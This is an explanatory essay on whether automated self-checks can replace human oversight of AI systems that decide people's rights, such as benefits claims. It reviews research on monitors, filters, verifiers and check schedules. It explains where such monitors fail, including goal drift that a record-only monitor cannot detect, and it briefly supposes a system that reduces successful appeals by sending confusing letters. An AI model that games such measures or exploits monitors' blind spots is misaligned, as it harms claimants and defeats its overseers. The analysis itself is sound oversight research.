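# Can automated self-checks replace human oversight of AI in protecting people's rights?

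## What self-checks and human overseers each do

Public agencies and companies use automated systems to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists welfare eligibility, medical diagnosis, recruitment and credit approval among these uses. Many of the systems rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and all of them make mistakes. Some mistakes violate fundamental rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and an effective remedy, which constitutions, human rights treaties and the EU Charter guarantee.

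One safeguard against such mistakes is a self-check, in which part of the AI system, or a second automated system, tests the AI system's output or behaviour without a person judging the case. Another is human oversight, in which people monitor the system, judge its output and can change or stop it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which gives human overseers the task of reducing, in particular, risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have been applied. Self-checks can run on every case at little cost, which raises the question of whether they could do this work instead.

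Suppose that a national benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 100,000 claims a year. The system reads the claimant's form, the tax authority's income records and any uploaded documents, applies the conditions in the benefits law, and grants or refuses the claim. Refused claimants receive a letter with reasons, and they can appeal. Most decisions are right, but some refusals are wrong. In one case, the income record belongs to a stranger with the same name. In another, a cleaner with several employers had one unusually good month, and the system took it for her normal pay. A third claimant falls under an exception to the residence rule that rarely appeared in the system's training data. To discover the first mistake, the agency needs information that is not in the file, for example from a payslip or a phone call to the claimant. The reference information for a case is the outside information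 needed to tell whether the output is right.

### Five kinds of self-check

Every self-check compares one thing with another, and the errors it can catch depend on the pair.

With a confidence threshold, the system compares its score for a decision, roughly its estimate of how likely the decision is to be right, with a preset number. If the score falls short, the system passes the claim to a caseworker, which engineers call deferral. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) examines a version with two thresholds. In the benefits agency, the system could grant claims that score above the upper threshold, refuse those below the lower one, and leave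 the rest to staff. Engineers can also train the system and its deferral rule together, so that the rule reflects how accurate the human experts are and what their time costs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a variant in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The decision goes through automatically if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several.

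The problem is that the same system produces both the score and the decision. The cleaner's odd month may well lower the score, but the stranger's income record probably won't, because nothing in that file looks unusual. The EDPS gives a similar example of a welfare system that should alert a human operator when income records conflict with the declared income, and warns against assuming that it will. Automated systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own abilities, and even a system that registers high uncertainty will carry on unless its designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person.

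An output filter compares the finished output with a set of forbidden outputs. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define such a filter as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns either block or pass. In practice it may be a list of banned phrases or a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. The benefits agency might forbid refusal letters that cite no legal ground, or letters that contain another claimant's data. Amer and colleagues separate two demands on a filter: that it block everything forbidden, and that it pass everything permitted. A filter can meet the first demand by blocking every letter and the second by blocking none, so the agency learns very little from a good score on only one of them. To judge any self-check, one has to know both its miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that it lets through, and its false alarm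 rate, the share of correct outputs that it flags as wrong. A filter can also act only on what is visible in the output, so all three wrong refusals could go out in letters that break none of the agency's rules for letters.

Agencies can also set a second AI model to review the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes three common ways to use a language model as a reviewer: it scores an answer against a written rubric, picks the better of two answers, or compares an answer with a reference answer. The handbook recommends the last for factual tasks on which the reviewer may lack reliable knowledge. The benefits agency has no reference answers, because it uses the system to work out the right decisions in the first place. Its second model would have to read the same file and apply a rubric. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) warns that the training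 data of reviewers working without a reference answer may not cover recent events, rare cases or specialised fields, and that these reviewers sometimes give wrong verdicts with full confidence. It proposes a reviewer that declines to give a verdict when it is unsure, with a threshold chosen so that, with high probability, the share of wrong verdicts among those it does give stays below a set limit. That would help with the residence exception if the reviewer can detect that it lacks the relevant knowledge. It would not help with the stranger's income record if the reviewer sees the same record. Errors that a system and its checker tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and a second model with the same training and inputs can make many of them.

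A running monitor ignores the single case and compares rates between groups of people. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, built a tool that reads decisions as they come in, recalculates the rates and raises an alarm when a gap passes a set bound. The simplest rule that it can enforce is demographic parity:

|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε

Here A = 1 could mean that the agency grants the claim, G says whether the claimant belongs to a protected group, and ε is the largest gap that the agency tolerates. The monitor needs only the decisions and the group. But a gap in grants need not be a gap in errors, because one group may contain more people who qualify. To compare errors, the monitor needs a rule such as equalized odds, one half of which reads:

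|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0, Y = 1)| ≤ ε

Ŷ is now the system's decision and Y is the truth, so one half of the rule compares how often the system grants claims to people who are in fact eligible, and the other half does the same for people who are not. Y is reference information, which can be slow to arrive. When Baumeister and colleagues applied their tool to data from COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the monitor needed data on whether each person had reoffended within two years of the screening. The benefits agency may never learn the truth, since an eligible claimant who is wrongly refused and does not appeal stays in the records as a correct refusal.

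A monitor can show where to look for errors without knowing which decisions are correct. Using the EU's public database of content moderation decisions, Baumeister and colleagues compared how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically in different languages during December 2025. The share stayed above 90 percent for Italian and English. For German it often dropped below 80 percent, but it came close to 100 percent at weekends. They suspect there were too few fluent human moderators, though the figures do not show whether any single decision was wrong. A monitor in the benefits agency might likewise detect a high refusal rate in a community where many people share a few surnames, a pattern the other self-checks would miss. It could not identify the claimant with the stranger's income record. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) presents another monitor of this type and states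 that it covers only fairness between groups.

Formal verifiers, finally, compare a statement with rules translated into logic. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built one for CalFresh, California's food assistance program, to test the explanations that counties send to applicants. A language model helps turn the state's eligibility regulations into a formal vocabulary and a set of constraints. The system encodes the county's explanation and the facts of the case in the same vocabulary. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions, checks whether the explanation, facts and constraints can all be true together. If they cannot, it returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the system traces these to the legal provisions they came from. Such a check might well catch a mishandled residence exception,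 if the facts that trigger it are in the file.

Two features of the CalFresh work limit how much human oversight it could replace. First, a failed check means that the explanation does not justify the decision under the law, but Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that the decision itself may still be correct. Second, the check depends on the facts it is given. Their 50 test cases came from a public register of appeal decisions, so the claimants had already contested the county's decisions at hearings run by people. A verifier that received only the agency's file would treat the stranger's income as fact, and its reasoning from that income would be valid.

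### What human oversight is

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They can have technical support, including automated warnings, so a fairness monitor on a supervisor's screen is a tool of human oversight. It becomes a possible replacement for the supervisor if it is set up to suspend the system by itself while nobody watches.

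In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement in a decision by its causal role. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her, and corrective if the process runs by default and she can step in to prevent, change or override the result. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If a benefits agency cannot send a refusal letter until a caseworker signs it, the caseworker is a gate, even if signing has become routine. If refusals go out after a waiting period unless a supervisor halts them, the supervisor is a switch. The two roles may look alike on an organisation chart, but the gate fails when the caseworker signs without reading, and the switch fails when the supervisor never notices the case.

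Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, and only where the person is prepared and able to intervene. A caseworker who clicks "approve" without judging anything is not overseeing the system, even though the process needs her click. One person can hold both roles, but they warn that someone whose action keeps the process going may lose the critical distance that supervision needs. A corrective overseer can stop a refusal before it takes effect, or review past refusals and have the system adjusted, which helps future claimants more than past ones. She can also set limits in advance, such as barring the system from refusing any claimant who has no fixed address.

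Deferral combines the two roles. A caseworker decides the claims that the system passes on, and the system decides the rest without prior human review. Unless a supervisor also samples those decisions, no person sees a confident wrong refusal until the claimant appeals.

Being in the right position is still not enough. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

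- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would avert it.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
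- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. Their counterexample is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

A supervisor at the benefits agency who sees the refusal letter but not the income record lacks epistemic access. If she needs a manager's permission to reopen a claim, and the manager never gives it, she lacks causal power. According to Sterz and colleagues, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, threatens every condition on the list except causal power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much a given job requires.

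Whether a self-check could be effective in the same sense as a human overseer depends on how one defines effectiveness. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, whichever of a filter and a caseworker prevents more wrongful refusals at an acceptable rate of false alarms is the better safeguard. The conditions of Sterz and colleagues describe an agent. They argue that the first three together make the overseer morally responsible for reducing the risk, and the fourth concerns the overseer's intentions. A filter has some causal power, since it can hold back a letter, and it does not get bored, but it would be odd to credit it with intentions or to blame it for a refusal. A self-check could therefore get better results than every caseworker and still not be an overseer in this second sense. Whether that matters depends on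 why the agency wanted an overseer.

### What "replace" can mean

The most modest proposal is to replace human review of each case. Self-checks would determine which refusals go out, and no caseworker would look at individual refusals. The results standard suits this proposal better than the others, because the agency could in principle measure how many wrongful refusals each arrangement lets through, if it had the reference information to recognise them.

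Replacing the audit of the whole system is a larger step. An audit checks whether the system wrongs people, whether it has got worse since last year, and whether the self-checks themselves work. Gaube and colleagues place such tasks in two separate layers. In the systemic layer, developers watch aggregate behaviour and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. An automated monitor can supply much of the data for both, but independence is harder to automate. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) holds that self-assessments work only when well-resourced independent bodies with expertise in fundamental rights back them. FRA is concerned with organisations that examine themselves, but the same concern applies to software that the organisation chose and tuned.

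Human overseers also have the authority to set the standards and must answer for the decisions. Each self-check described above depends on something that somebody must decide: the number below which the system defers, the list of forbidden letters, the reviewer's rubric, or the reading of the law that goes into the verifier. Neither formula in the monitor gives a value for ε, the tolerable gap in wrongful refusals between two groups. That value depends on what the agency owes its claimants, which more data on claims will not settle. An AI system could propose a number, and some agency might even adopt it unread, but a claimant, a court or a parliament would still need someone to hold accountable for it.

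The answer may differ for each of the three. An agency could stop having staff read individual claims but keep outside auditors and an accountable minister. It could instead have a caseworker review every refusal but have no one examine the overall pattern, which may protect claimants less.

Defenders of human oversight also make claims of different strength. Some argue that human judgement is irreplaceable for now, because today's self-checks miss too many problems or miss the ones that matter most. Experiments on current models provide direct evidence about this claim, but their results go out of date quickly, and better technology could make the claim false. Others argue that human judgement is irreplaceable in principle, however much the technology improves. Experiments cannot establish this second claim, which needs either a proof or a moral argument.

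Amer and colleagues prove that, for some rules, no program can both block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if the language model can produce any text. The proof does not set a minimum average error rate or show that a person would do better. One could also argue on moral grounds that someone who loses a benefit is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it, and no accuracy figure would refute that.

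A self-check cannot detect the mistake in the stranger's income record from the claimant's file alone, however much computation it uses, because the file lacks the necessary information. This is not a limit in principle, since a self-check with access to the employer's payroll could find the mistake. A caseworker who had only the file would miss it too.

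## Formal arguments about what a system can verify about itself

The stranger's income record is an instance of a general result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a preprint from October, prove that a checker that reads only a system's own record must miss some mistakes or raise false alarms. They also conclude that AI systems that serve human purposes need human judgement, at least when somebody has to set or change the systems' goals. The proof is short and hard to dispute, but the conclusion about human judgement needs a premise that the proof does not establish.

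### Two cases with the same record

In Li and colleagues' model, a system works in steps and leaves a record of its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs, which together are everything it can read. A person or institution with the authority to do so, called the principal, sets the system's goal. The system drifts if the goal it pursues in the world differs from the one the principal set. A monitor reads the record and returns a verdict of "drift" or "no drift". The monitor certifies the system only if its verdict is right in every run that could occur in the deployment.

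Suppose two possible runs leave the same record σ, but the system kept its goal in one and drifted in the other. A monitor M that reads only the record returns the same verdict, M(σ), for both runs, so it is wrong in one of them. The proof makes no assumption about the monitor's size, design or training, and it holds even if M is not computable. Randomizing the verdict does not help either. If the monitor answers "no drift" to σ with probability r, it is right with probability r in the first run and 1 − r in the second. These add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2.

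Li and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that must update service *a*. The agent can reach the service only through an alias, a label that another part of the network translates into an address. The alias leads to *a* in one environment and to *b* in the other. The agent receives the same responses in both, so its record is the same even though it has updated the wrong service in the second. The benefits agency has the same problem when two people share a name, because "Income of J. Meyer" looks the same in the file whichever J. Meyer earned the money.

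More monitors do not help if they all read σ, because any rule for combining their verdicts also depends on σ alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual engineering calculation for redundancy, in which two components that fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n². Two independent reviewers that each miss one error in 100 would together miss one in 10,000. But the calculation does not apply to correlated errors, such as those of two reviewers that read the same file. Only experiments can show how often real AI models share errors in less extreme cases.

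The proposition applies only if such a pair of runs exists. Li and colleagues say that one has to establish this for each deployment, and that a goal set from outside does not by itself create a pair. Many checks have no such pair because the agency's records determine the verdict, as when checking whether a refusal letter cites a legal ground or whether the system added up the income figures correctly. Li and colleagues accept that in these cases the system can run with almost no outside input, as long as someone has reviewed the specification and the verifier beforehand.

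The result also concerns only perfect verdicts. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary-looking files contains a stranger's income. A monitor that passes all of them is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, and the agency might accept that. But the agency could not learn the monitor's accuracy from the files alone. A person or another system would have to compare a sample of them with reference information.

Li and colleagues also state exactly when outside information Z, combined with σ, is enough to determine the correct verdict. It is enough if and only if any two possible runs with the same σ and Z also have the same correct verdict. A second copy of the tax record fails this test because it is the same whether or not the claimant earned the money. A payslip that shows a different employer might pass.

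### What an audit of citations needed

The problem also arises outside public administration, in the references of scientific papers. A reference with authors, a title, a journal and a year may look the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Li and colleagues point out that a checker has to search the literature to find out, since the citing paper does not contain the answer.

In *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues report such a search of 2,471,758 papers from an open-access archive of biomedical research. The papers were published between January 2023 and February 2026. About 97.1 million of their references carried an identifier from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. For each of these, the system retrieved the matching PubMed record and compared it with the details given in the citing paper. Software removed mismatches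 caused by formatting, and a language model screened the rest for harmless variations such as an abbreviated title. The system then searched four databases for the remaining references and classified those found in none of them as fabricated.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The true figures could be higher or lower. Three reviewers examined 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and their results put its precision at 91 percent, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven was a false alarm. Topaz and colleagues do not estimate what share of fabricated references the system missed, and they left out the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier. Practical Neurology notes that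 the audit could not determine the cause. Possible causes include careless use of AI writing tools, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research.

The audit supports the point about outside information, but gives less support to the idea that the information must come from a person. The papers had passed peer review, and Topaz and colleagues write that fabricated references are hard to detect in peer review because they often have the correct format, real researchers' names and plausible dates. A reviewer who reads the bibliography without looking anything up lacks the same information as software that does so. An automated system got that information from databases. People built the system and tested it on a sample, but they did not have to check each of the 97.1 million references.

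People still had to act on the results. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected articles at the time of the audit. The researchers recommend that publishers verify the references in every manuscript, a task software could largely perform.

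### Whether a system will keep its goal forever

A monitor may have all the information it needs about a system's present state and still be unable to predict its future behavior. Li and colleagues show that no algorithm can determine from a system's description, correctly and in finite time for every system, whether that system will keep its goal forever.

They derive this from the halting problem. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. Li and colleagues turn this question into one about goals:

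1. Take any program P and any input x, and build a system that starts with the authorised goal.
2. At each step, the system acts on its current goal and also runs one more instruction of P on x in the background.
3. If P stops, the system switches to a different goal and never switches back.

This system keeps its authorised goal forever if and only if P never halts on x. An algorithm that could determine whether any given system of this kind keeps its goal would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A team of verifiers cannot do it either, because a single program could simulate the whole team.

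*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) also uses the halting problem to derive limits on judging programs. It explains that simulating a program that stops will eventually show that it stops, but a simulation still running after a billion steps has not shown whether the program will ever stop. Similarly, the agency could run one of these artificial systems and eventually see it change its goal, but no amount of running would confirm that the goal will never change.

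The theorem rules out only a procedure that gives an answer for every system, is always right and covers an unlimited future. An agency can still do a great deal of useful checking if it gives up any one of these requirements.

The agency could settle for a guarantee over a finite period, that the system will behave correctly until the next review, say for 100,000 claims. If the environment is fixed and the system has no random elements, a verifier can simulate that many steps and check the results. In practice the agency does not know next year's claims, and simulating every possible set of them would take an infeasible amount of computation, which is a different kind of obstacle from the one in the theorem.

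A probabilistic guarantee could also be acceptable. A procedure that wrongly approves a system at most one time in a thousand does not have to be right about every program, so it would not solve the halting problem.

Alternatively, the verifier could approve a system when it finds a proof that the goal cannot change, reject it when it finds a counterexample, and otherwise return "undecided". A benefits program with fixed rules and no means of rewriting them may be easy to approve. The agency could decline to buy any system that the verifier cannot approve, though this would exclude some safe systems.

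If the verifier defers and the agency gives the undecided system to an expert, she may notice a proof that the software missed, but the theorem gives no reason to think she can settle every case. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that settling every case would need an ability that no computer has, and that one would have to argue separately that any person or device has it.

### How far apart the checks can be

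Since nobody can certify every system in advance, Li and colleagues conclude that systems must be checked while they run. They give a formula for the maximum interval between checks.

Imagine that the benefits agency has moved from a system that decides claims in one go to an AI agent that handles each application in 100 steps. It requests documents, matches records, calculates entitlements, drafts letters, and starts or stops payments. Let p be the lowest probability that a step is correct, given that all the steps before it were correct. A step can include the agent's own checking and retrying. The probability that L steps in a row are all correct is then at least p^L. If the agency wants this probability to be at least τ before any outside check, it needs p^L ≥ τ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln p is negative, gives the largest number of steps allowed between checks:

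L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.693 / 0.0513, or about 13.5, so L* = 13. The probability that all 13 steps are correct is at least 0.513, and with 14 steps that lower bound drops to 0.488. The steps don't have to be independent, because p already takes the earlier steps into account.

L* is sensitive to both p and τ. If p rises to 0.99, L* rises to 68, which is why Li and colleagues expect better AI to need fewer checks. If p stays at 0.95 and the agency wants τ = 0.9, it has to check every two steps. An agency that sets τ = 0.5 accepts that nearly half of the segments may contain an error when they reach the check. If its decisions affect whether people can pay their rent, it may well want a higher target.

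The formula does not include how good the checks are. For this, Li and colleagues introduce q, the lowest probability that a check finds and corrects an error that is present, and they set it at 0.99 in their example. They also assume that a check never spoils work that was correct. With a check every 13 steps, 100 steps need eight checks, the last one at the end. Given that the earlier checks succeeded, the probability that the work is correct after a check is at least

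0.5133 + 0.4867 × 0.99 ≈ 0.99513

and the probability that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most

1 − 0.99513⁸ ≈ 0.0383, or 3.83 percent.

If the agency makes only one check, after step 100, the agent has almost certainly gone wrong somewhere by then, since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. The probability that an error remains after the check is at most

(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) × 0.01 ≈ 0.00994, or 0.994 percent.

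The 3.83 percent for eight checks and the 0.994 percent for one check describe different events, so they do not show that the seven extra checks make things almost four times worse. If the check after step 39 misses a mismatched income record and the check after step 52 corrects it, this counts as a failure in the 3.83 percent, although the final decision is right. The 0.994 percent counts only errors that remain at the end. If the last of the eight checks also corrected 99 percent of the errors that earlier checks had missed, the probability of a wrong final result would be at most 1 percent under the eight-check schedule as well. Both figures are also upper limits, and the true probabilities may be much lower. Li and colleagues warn that the bounds cannot show which schedule is better.

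A single final check may come too late to prevent irreversible harm. If the agent stops a payment at step 20 and the claimant loses her flat before the check at step 100, the check can correct the file but can't undo the eviction. The model accounts for this by counting a correction as successful only if no irreversible limit has been broken along the way, which makes it doubtful that one late check could reach the same q as several early ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a check before every serious irreversible action, regardless of the formula's result.

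The assumption that checks never spoil correct work is also optimistic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones. If each check spoiled 1 percent of the correct work that reached it, the same calculation for eight checks would give about 7.7 percent instead of 3.83 percent. An agency would have to measure p, q and this spoiling rate on cases where it knows the right answer, so it cannot set its schedule without reference information. The formula is the same whether a caseworker or a payroll lookup performs the check.

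### Whether the outside information must come from people

Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for any point where outside information or judgement enters a system, and they accept that data, sensors and other software can be anchors. The audit of citations, for example, used four databases. An automatic query to the employer might serve as one for the stranger's income record.

Connecting the payroll database may only move the problem. The payroll entry becomes part of the record, and there may be a new pair of cases, one in which the employer entered the right person and one in which it did not. The agency can add the claimant's bank statements, but these might also contain errors. At some point it has to rely on a source without checking it further. That is a good reason to ask who chose the source and why, but a caseworker has the same limitation and also has to trust a payslip or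 a voice on the phone.

The proof covers any monitor whose verdict depends on the record alone, so people who read only the record face the same limit as machines. A caseworker often knows more than the record contains. She may remember that two people called J. Meyer live on the same street, or that a certain employer often submits its figures late. This extra information can make her a better checker than software that has only the record, but the agency could give some of it to the software.

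Li and colleagues begin their paper with mathematical logic that may seem to favour people more directly. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. One of these is the statement that the system is consistent. In 1939 Turing examined what happens if one adds this statement as a new axiom and then repeats the process. If each step is well chosen, every true statement of a certain basic kind becomes provable at some stage, but no machine can always recognise which continuations are valid. Turing called the capacity to recognise them "intuition" and the capacity to work within rules "ingenuity". The theorems do not show that people reliably have this intuition, and comparing two income records does not require a caseworker to extend a system of arithmetic.

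Li and colleagues call human judgement ineliminable because they restrict their argument to AI systems that serve human purposes, and define the principal as a person or institution with the authority to set the goal. A system that revised its own goal without this authority would no longer be pursuing an authorised goal, however sensible the revision. The need for people therefore follows from the premises, and Li and colleagues say that who may revise a goal is a normative question. Someone who thinks an AI system could legitimately set goals for a benefits agency would reject the premise that only people have this authority, and neither the proposition about records nor the halting result would count against that view. The reasons for reserving this authority to people are moral and legal.

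Even if one accepts the premise, the conclusion is weaker than the title suggests. It requires only that the authority behind a goal can be traced to people or institutions. If a parliament passed a benefits law and a minister approved the system that applies it, that condition would be met without anyone reviewing the system's refusals. Li and colleagues do want a person to sign off where the governing rules require someone to answer for a decision, but that requirement comes from the rules rather than from the argument.

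### The person as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses another of Turing's ideas, the oracle machine, to describe how much a person contributes. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue with the answer, without any access to how the oracle reached it. In this model the person is the oracle, and Chiodo and colleagues stress that they do not assume she is right, consistent or well rested.

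They count only what they call real queries. A question to the person is a real query if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The person can stop the system, but she cannot otherwise affect the result. A benefits supervisor with only a stop button is in this position.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, and the answer is the result. The system prepares the file, and a caseworker chooses whether to grant or refuse the claim.
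- In involved interaction there are several, with no limit fixed in advance. The system might ask a caseworker whether two income records belong to the same person, use her answer to recalculate the claim, and then ask whether an exception to the residence rule applies.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the system is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. It can also be more practical, since twenty yes-or-no questions are easier to manage than a single choice among the more than one million possible combinations of answers. With many exchanges, however, it becomes hard to say whose contribution caused a bad result. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off between explanation and responsibility as unavoidable. That may be too strong, since an agency could record each question and answer, but they argue that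 even a full record may not show how much any one answer mattered.

A count of queries does not measure whether the person can answer them well. Chiodo and colleagues discuss the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, in which the human driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car's system detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and repeatedly misclassified her. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person needs to react. The driver made mistakes too, as she had been looking down, but the system also did not give her information that she could have used several seconds earlier.

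Chiodo and colleagues assume that a person is needed, so the model cannot show it. They describe the human's task as the one that nobody could automate, and add that the law or morality may require a person to answer even where a machine could. In the mathematics, an oracle is any source of answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses a similar machine to study the oversight of AI, and there the oracle can stand for human judgement, search results, sensor observations or the output of other software. If the agency used a payroll query instead of a caseworker to compare income records, the program that sends the question could stay unchanged.

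### Guarantees relative to a specification

Dalrymple and colleagues instead ask how much one could prove about an AI system if the standard were already written down. Their programme, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

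They think this is necessary because tests alone can miss serious failures. Testers may find nothing wrong with a system, and users may then find a weakness within a day of its release. A proof can cover cases nobody thought to test. The halting result does not block their programme, because they do not promise a verdict on every possible system.

Each guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, so a specification that the verifier has proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that lower bound is about 90 percent. If the benefits agency's world model assumed that all income records were correctly matched, a proof that the system never refuses an eligible claimant would not protect the claimant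 whose record shows a stranger's income. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to such objections that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then inspect those assumptions, but someone still has to check whether they are true.

The specification is harder to write correctly for rights than for machinery. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can use a measurable substitute, such as the number of successful appeals, but under Goodhart's law a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A system optimized to reduce successful appeals might do so by making appeals less likely, for example by sending letters that claimants find hard to understand.

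Li and colleagues object that formal verification takes the specification as given, and ask what justifies relying on it. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the specification to express the risks that society accepts, and they say collective deliberation should ideally determine those risks. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two specifications give different results. The benefits agency could use such a tool to list the claimants it would treat differently under demographic parity and under equalized odds. The agency would still have to choose between the two rules, since a verifier could prove compliance with either.

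## Legal and moral arguments for a human decision

Somebody has to choose which fairness rule an agency applies, and many governments also want a person to have the final say on individual decisions. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of a right to have important AI decisions reviewed by a person with final authority.

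Four arguments support such a right even where a self-check is accurate:

- Protecting rights can require weighing circumstances that no specification lists in advance.
- People must be able to contest a decision before someone who is able to change it.
- Someone must answer for the decision.
- A decision made only by a machine may offend the dignity of the person it concerns.

Li and colleagues' premise about who may set an AI system's goals would have to rest on arguments like these.

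### Circumstances that no specification lists

EU law forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) examines how the EU's Court of Justice and national courts decide such cases. The claimant must first show that a particular harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with how others in a similar situation are treated. The other side can then try to justify the rule. Wachter and colleagues find very few fixed definitions or thresholds for these steps, and judges settle most of them case by case.

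Judges have to decide whom to count in a discrimination case, for example. If someone claims that Amazon's recruitment software discriminates, the relevant population could be everyone in the world who might see the job advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. Each choice may produce a different gap between groups. Judges also have to decide who is in a similar situation. In one case, the question was whether clinical therapists and pharmacists do equal work.

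Courts do not always assess discrimination in the same way. In *Jyske Finans*, a claimant challenged a Danish law that required extra identification from citizens of non-EU countries who wanted a car loan. The Court of Justice held that country of birth is not enough to presume that someone belongs to an ethnic group. The Swedish Labour Court was less strict in a case about a job that required applicants to speak Swedish. It accepted that the requirement could indirectly discriminate against anyone who was not Swedish, but found it justified.

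The *Parris* case shows how hard it would be to put such judgements into a fairness monitor. David Parris's partner could not get a survivor's pension because the couple had not entered a civil partnership before Parris turned 60, which the law did not yet allow. Parris claimed discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation, but the Court held that a rule that discriminates on neither ground separately cannot discriminate through their combination. A monitor could easily calculate the gap for older gay men, but this would not settle whether the gap counts as discrimination, and many lawyers have criticised the Court's answer.

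Wachter and colleagues call the courts' approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as deliberate and useful. A developer who picks one measure and one threshold and writes them into software takes over a decision that belongs to judges. But Wachter and colleagues want software to help with the measuring, because automated discrimination is hard to notice. A woman who loses a job to a minimum height rule can see the rule, but if an algorithm places her in an unfavourable category, she may never learn that the category exists. They therefore propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which roughly compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals among people who are alike in relevant respects. All courts would then have the same kind of evidence, and judges would still decide what it means.

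The title of their article is stronger than the argument. A parliament could pass a law that fixes the groups, the comparison and the largest permitted gap, and software could apply that law. The obstacle to automation is therefore largely a choice by legislators, who could reverse it if they were willing to give up the courts' ability to respond to unforeseen cases. Wachter and colleagues accept that the present flexibility also lets would-be discriminators choose the measure that suits them best. A capable AI system might also learn to predict the Court's rulings, but a correct prediction would not give it the authority to settle what ought to count as discrimination, which was the dispute in *Parris*.

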